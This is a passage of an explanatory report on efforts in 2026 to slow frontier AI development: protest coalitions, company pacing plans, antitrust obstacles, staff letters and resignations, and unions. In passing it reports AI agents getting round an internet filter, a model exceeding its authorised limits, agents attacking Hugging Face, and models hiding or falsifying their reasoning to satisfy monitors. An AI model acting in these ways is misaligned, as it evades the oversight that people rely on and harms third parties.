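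The London march in February 2026 tried to unite people worried about AI's present harms with people worried about extinction. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group that a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped to start. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI is developed. Its co-founder told Transformer, for *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, that the two concerns need not compete. The marchers ended the day by discussing their fears in small groups. PauseAI's leaders say that people who had come because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own, though the leaders had an interest in that outcome. People with other concerns also influence PauseAI. An Australian PauseAI volunteer, commenting on da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than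 about other grievances.

Groups also disagree about whether to work with AI companies. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited technology executives to its conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on principles for beneficial AI. By 2026 the institute was keeping executives out. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* reports that one of its directors thought companies had dominated the earlier discussions.

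### Left and right in one room

In January 2026 about 90 people met in a New Orleans Marriott at the institute's invitation. None knew who else was coming until they walked in, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

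The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. By the institute's count, it has 33 principles, including mandatory labels for AI systems, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Groups from all four categories signed it, including PauseAI, ControlAI, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

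Humans First tried to unite left and right in a single organisation. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and in March 2026 dozens of people came to its meeting in a New York church hall. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, was known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, while Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, represented Trump's supporters. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that exactly a month after the meeting, Humans First became a conservatives-only group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

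Kremer said that the left and the right use different words and work in different ways. Groups from both sides can sign the same declaration and explain it to their own members in their own language, but a single organisation has to choose one set of words for its website. Kremer's first press release, for example, attacked the technology billionaires who had "deplatformed President Trump", and a left-wing member could hardly have issued it.

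The narrower group could reach people a mixed group might not. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. This is a form of licensing, which is a strict demand to come from conservatives who usually want less government.

The looser alliance lasted longer. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon both appeared at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. The Future of Life Institute helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations coordinate policy and test campaign messages. None of this had persuaded President Trump, who called the warnings about AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*.

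### Donors, alarm and Anthropic

Critics say a few rich people are paying for what looks like a popular movement. The publisher Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of repackaging a regulatory programme for conservatives. The Center for AI Safety's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the centre for several years, and that Humans First had taken no money from him and had already separated from the centre when she joined.

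The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda, says the effective altruism movement spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total includes grants to non-profits and left-of-centre political causes, so it is a poor measure of how much went into slowing AI.

PauseAI depends on a few donors, and its largest funder is an institute that itself has a very large donor. PauseAI wants its national groups to raise their own money. The French group has more than 100 paying members and pays its own staff, but most of the others are far from able to do this.

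Critics also say that the groups exaggerate, and that frightened followers may turn violent. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported to police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. The following April a 20-year-old man who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence.

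PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. One of its leaders argued that peaceful protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Two cases are too few to show whether these groups make violence more or less likely. The risk of inspiring violence is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast of catastrophe is correct.

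The third charge is that the groups serve Anthropic. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Crozier (2026) makes a related claim in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

The protest groups treat Anthropic as an opponent, even though Public First depends heavily on its money and the company shares donors and former colleagues with much of the AI safety world. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026 started there. PauseAI's demand would also stop Anthropic from training its next frontier model, whereas the company could easily accept many of the safety rules its allies propose.

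## Why are leading AI companies asking to be slowed down?

Only months before it began asking for limits on the whole industry, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause its own development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, had committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

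A company can hold both positions without contradicting itself. In the two-company game, the company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff, so a company may refuse to pause alone and still want a rule that also binds its rivals. But the change also showed how easily a company can drop a voluntary promise, which is a reason to be cautious about the voluntary measures that followed.

### From disclosure to a speed limit

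Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make AI companies disclose what they do. In June 2026 it also called for independent testing of the most capable models and a government agency that could block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. These rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

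On 12 September Amodei addressed the pace of AI development. His plan would place evaluators inside AI companies, much as regulators place supervisors inside large banks. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic agreed to admit them without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits. He expected laws to take time, so he urged companies to start setting standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

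Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Hassabis also agreed publicly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk did not name any policy he supported.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His argument is weaker for accidents that harm someone other than the customer, as the Hugging Face attack did.

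On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. These measures concern oversight rather than speed, so Zuckerberg could sign without accepting that the industry should slow down.

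### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies, based on five principles. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
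2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
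5. **Pacing.** An agency would enforce Amodei's capability thresholds, for training as well as deployment.

The fourth principle, a wait between new models, would restrict fast development much more than slow development. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model with the help of the last one. It can produce about three models a year, or two with a 60-day wait after each. If AI did nearly all the work and each model took only 10 days, the company could produce 36 models a year without the wait but only five with it. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

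The example assumes that nothing happens during the wait. In practice a company could keep working with its older models, so the wait would slow it down less. It could also release a series of small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". An agency would have to define that phrase and measure capabilities well enough to apply it.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. But an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Diario TI. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes. The draft better reflects what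 Anthropic was asking for in October than the essay does, but the company may have changed its position since.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a short OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

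OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

*P* = exp[ −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

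A perplexity score depends on which text the company uses and how the model divides it into pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much better at difficult tasks without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is why OpenAI would use other tests as well. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure how far a model surpasses a person, so somebody would have to decide which score is too far.

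| | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | Training, internal use and release, with a wait between generations | How far superintelligence may surpass people |
| Who would have to comply | Frontier companies under US law | Laboratories that accept shared standards |
| Who would enforce it | Government agencies, helped by licensed testers | Not specified |
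| What it leaves open | The capability thresholds, and how to bind Chinese companies | The first limit, who checks compliance and the penalty for breaking it |

The plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei would let an agency stop a company that disagreed with it. Altman and Brockman give the government no specific role, although they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should surpass human intelligence. The plans share some ground, since both make further progress depend on safety and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

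### What the companies actually delayed

The table lists the main pauses and delays. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the September entries come from the Associated Press and Reuters. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* covers Anthropic's measures in November. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times, is training by trial and reward.

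| Company and time | What it paused or delayed | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations, and the riskier environments in which its models train | Training pause lasted several weeks |
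| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | No end date announced |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, by November | The general release of some frontier models | On hold until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model | Delayed to January 2027 or later |

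OpenAI stopped work in September after an agent in a training run got round its internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Altman and Brockman later described the September pause in the past tense, and by the end of November OpenAI was assessing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests OpenAI had resumed at least part of the work.

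Anthropic's main delay lasts at least six weeks. The company wants to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. But smaller research projects are continuing, and the company could recover some of the time if those projects make the eventual training run more efficient. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. As a trial, it now waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to improve the capabilities of later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

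Both companies kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay, and two more powerful models on 9 November. It restricted one of those to approved organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

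### Fear, profit or pressure?

If the executives are sincerely afraid, we would expect them to make sacrifices that nobody forces on them. If they want a commercial advantage, they should prefer rules that hurt rivals more than their own companies, and ask for them when it helps the business. If they are responding to pressure from staff and incidents, they should show restraint soon after resignations and accidents, and less of it when people stop paying attention.

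Anthropic's pretraining delay is fairly consistent with sincere fear. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and no law required it. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause had "a real competitive cost". Altman also admitted that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduces. The two-company game, unlike fear, explains why Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself while proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone. The longer wait would hurt Anthropic more if it were the only company waiting.

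Some critics think Anthropic didn't choose the delay. One, quoted by Freedom Bunker, claims that the company missed its schedule and presented the failure as moral restraint. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October, according to the same article. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus, which makes the delay more credible. The prospectus described the delay as a step to protect the model's weights from theft. Keeping the weights from criminals makes the public safer, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

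David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes the commercial argument most forcefully. He had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning getting rules that serve the company they regulate. In September, according to Clubic, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said they were seeking an antitrust exemption as a pretext for building a cartel. Freedom Bunker reports that Sacks also said Amodei should not run Anthropic if he sincerely thinks its technology might wipe people out.

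Anthropic could gain from Amodei's rules if complying cost it less than it cost its rivals. But a wait that applies to everyone wouldn't by itself let Anthropic catch up. If a rival finishes a model 60 days before Anthropic and both must wait 90 days, the rival is still 60 days ahead. The wait would help Anthropic if the rival would otherwise use its better model to pull further ahead, and would hurt Anthropic in the same way if Anthropic were the leader. Anyone alleging regulatory capture therefore needs evidence about the companies' relative positions, which change from one model to the next.

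The stock-market listing is harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public during the summer, before Amodei's first essay. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest listing on record, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that the company uses existential risk as marketing. Warnings about a product's power can attract investors, but they can also frighten investors or lead to expensive rules, so the timing fits either a sales campaign or an honest warning.

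Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests investors did not expect it to do the company serious damage. But one day's share price is poor evidence about whether restraint helps a company financially. The shares had fallen the week before, and there was also speculation that day about a mathematical breakthrough that could weaken encryption, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

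Pressure from incidents explains OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face incident, and its September pause came within days of a new failure. At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about superintelligence just before the September essay, and Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, said Coxon was right. Employees of several companies had also published a letter in July asking for help in slowing automated AI development. But Anthropic had asked for binding tests and a power to block models in June, before any of these events. The incidents may have persuaded Amodei to ask for a slowdown as well, as he says they did, but they can't explain why he already wanted regulation.

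These explanations can all be partly true. Anthropic recruits people who care about safety, so an executive who ignored their fears would also lose valuable staff. The Democratic victories in November made a federal safety law more likely, which gave every company a reason to influence its wording. Anthropic's early requests and costly delay make its fear hard to dismiss as an act. Its interests are clearer in the details, such as the reported attempt to override state laws. OpenAI's pauses closely followed incidents, so a test of its motives would be whether it slows down again when nothing has gone wrong.

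Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is sincere enough to be worth arguing with, but objects to his "Race to the Top", the strategy of getting rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic has to stay near the front to do this best, so it races to build superintelligence while asking for limits on that race. Amodei admits that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, and Mowshowitz argues that this weakens the case for developing AI so fast. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which could make rivals overestimate how much those practices help with hiring.

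### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis to agree among themselves on a slower pace, even if all four want one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, which means that the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm.

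An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output. The law firm thinks a safety argument probably wouldn't save the agreement if a court decided its only purpose was to restrict production. The companies would be in a better legal position if they agreed to fund safety research together and each chose its own timetable. But then they would lose the assurance that the others were slowing down, which was the reason for an agreement.

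Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreement to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer, of the consumer group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have weakened their own case by stressing the slowdown, because economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. Clubic cites a European case in which carmakers paid fines of about $1 billion because they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could face a similar charge if a shared safety standard became the most that any of them would do.

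Even without an antitrust exemption, AI companies can each slow down on their own, test models jointly or warn each other about attacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this kind of cooperation with cybersecurity, where the antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law. Discussing release dates or training budgets with competitors would be much riskier. A 1984 law on joint research gives only partial protection.

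A company can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter saying whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Companies had less general advice to rely on in 2026 because the department and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. Amato (2026) reports in *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* that the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but gave no date for issuing them. Even with official guidance, private plaintiffs could still sue.

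Four subscribers to AI services have already sued. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through public statements on 12 September, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public support for an essay is much weaker evidence than a contract with dates and limits. They may also struggle to show that customers got less, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models later that month.

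Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

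Antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from competition. Lina Khan, who held the job under Biden, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a specific concern.

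Amodei's November plan avoids much of this difficulty. If Congress orders every frontier company to wait 60 days, they do not need to make an agreement with each other. Altman and Brockman's shared standards carry more legal risk if the companies set the limits themselves, because competitors would then be agreeing on how capable their products may become.

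## How do engineers and trade unions affect the pace?

Companies that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust case, but engineers can press their own employer to slow down. The people who design and train frontier models can delay a new one by refusing to work on it or by quitting. Most trade unions represent people who work where AI is used rather than developed, and they try to limit what employers may do with it.

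### What gives engineers power, and what limits it

Very few people can do the most advanced work on frontier models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the highest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Engineers also see how unreleased models behave in internal tests, so the public has a reason to listen when they are worried.

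OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff used their power to bring him back, not to slow the company down. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put at risk.

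Share ownership is one of the main limits on engineers' power. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, so engineers give some up if they leave early and gain by staying if the company grows quickly. Confidentiality terms are another limit. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit papers promising never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

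Engineers can also easily join a rival. If ten researchers leave one laboratory over safety and join another, the first may slow down, but the second gains them. A departure slows the whole industry only if the person stops doing this work or persuades others to stop.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch and 1,171 by the next day. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As in the two-company game, nobody wants to slow down alone, and the signatories added that the means to coordinate a slowdown do not yet exist.

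As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories asked for a way to pause or slow AI development in case AI began to advance faster than people could control it. They did not ask for a pause or slowdown at that point, so ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates the request. They proposed no speed limit or date, and they did not threaten to stop work if the government ignored them.

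The signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry:

- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah
- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer
- **Google:** Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI

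Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter, so their employees' signatures are weak evidence of a staff revolt at either company. An Anthropic engineer risked little by signing the same text as the chief executive. The Meta signatures are more surprising, because Mark Zuckerberg argued in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to ABC7.

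Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down the race. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that such coordination might be necessary. Knowing that a rival's engineers are worried makes it easier to propose a rule that binds everyone, although the incentive to race remains.

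### Resignations, dismissals and whistleblowing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that had over 115 million views within two days (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares in it were due, but still owned shares in OpenAI.

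Coxon, who knew the models well, told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, agreed with Coxon and said that the company had no plan yet. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

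A few weeks later David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic. On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* notes that all three had been posting about AI safety. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so.

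The three then wrote an open letter asking OpenAI's board and safety committees to protect open discussion of risks and to make sure people could still monitor advanced models. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it does not fire people for raising concerns, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the reply. The company declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who wants to show a worrying result to an outside evaluator now has reason to fear for her job.

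Whistleblower laws only sometimes protect engineers who report safety concerns. Most of these laws cover people who report that an employer has broken the law, but a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage serious safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. To be covered, they must report the danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not give the same protection to employees who take the information to a newspaper or an independent research group.

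### The staff who want training stopped

By November some staff wanted far more than the July letter had asked for. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources said that some of these models hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

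The article's sources are more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies. It doesn't give the number who want training stopped. Some later coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, loosely attributes the warning to the companies' staff in general. The article is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but it doesn't show that most of their engineers wanted to stop.

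Staff also discussed whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal, which would slow releases but not the growth of capabilities. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Amodei announced his six-week pretraining delay six days after the article appeared. The article can't have caused it, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus. The same worries may have influenced the decision before the press reported them, but Amodei has not credited his staff with it. He has said the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

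Politicians reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Unlike a complaint to a manager, testimony to Congress would reach people who can make rules for every company, not only the employees' own.

### A union at Google DeepMind

A union gives engineers a way to act together and makes it harder to single anyone out. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They hoped to make DeepMind the world's first unionised frontier laboratory. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, 98% of CWU members there voted in favour. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

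The campaign is mainly about military use of AI, not how fast Google develops it. The workers want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, restore its promise not to build AI weapons, and let staff refuse work on moral grounds. *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, a ZNetwork piece by union members, notes that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and argues that Google could give its staff the same assurances.

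But the workers have considered a "research strike", which would slow development. They would do their other work but nothing likely to improve core products such as Google's Gemini models. One employee told The National that staff had already raised their concerns through petitions and at company meetings, and that managers had ignored them (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Protesters can also lose their jobs. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

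Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily, but agreed to talks through Acas, the British mediation service. The talks did not satisfy the unions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), they applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. At the start of December, DeepMind's staff were still waiting to vote.

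A third union, Prospect, signed an agreement with Google in November, days after new British rules on union access to workplaces came into force. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Prospect can now talk to Google's staff across the UK. It does not yet have the right to bargain for them.

If the CWU and Unite win recognition, they will have a right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that these negotiations would not cover business strategy. Google's lawyers argue that they would not cover which contracts and technologies staff work on either. British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters, which include how work is allocated. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects fits this requirement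 better than a demand that Google cancel a contract or train models more slowly.

The workers may still have some influence because they are hard to replace. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account, describes how Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts and then published her employment terms, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. The company is now looking to change that clause in existing contracts. This would make it easier for researchers to speak publicly but would not give them a say over what they build.

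### How a contract can slow AI at work

Most union agreements on AI cover people who might have to use it or compete with it. A contract can ban a particular use or require the employer to negotiate first. It can also make automation less profitable. Suppose a port operator can buy equipment for $1.2 million that replaces two workers, who each cost $200,000 a year. The equipment pays for itself in three years, or in six if the contract requires the operator to keep one of the workers. With the longer wait, the operator may decide not to buy it.

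The Hollywood writers' agreement of September 2023, which ended a strike of nearly five months, combines these methods. A studio might want to have a chatbot write a first draft and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract removes the incentive to do this, because AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material and so can't reduce the writer's pay or credit. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. It can't require them to use AI software, though they may choose to if the studio agrees. The agreement left the writers' copyright claims over AI training unresolved.

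The agreement did not ban AI from film and television, and it could not protect writers from other threats to their jobs. Television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, according to the Writers Guild of America, but the strike and a fall in the number of new series are much more likely causes than AI. How much work the AI clause preserved for writers is hard to estimate, because nobody knows how many scripts studios would have tried to generate without it.

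American dockworkers negotiated stricter terms. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association called off contract talks after discovering that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process lorries without union members. In October, about 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. Their new contract, which runs until September 2030, bans equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, but must agree on staffing with the union. According to press reports, this means one extra dockworker for each new crane of some types.

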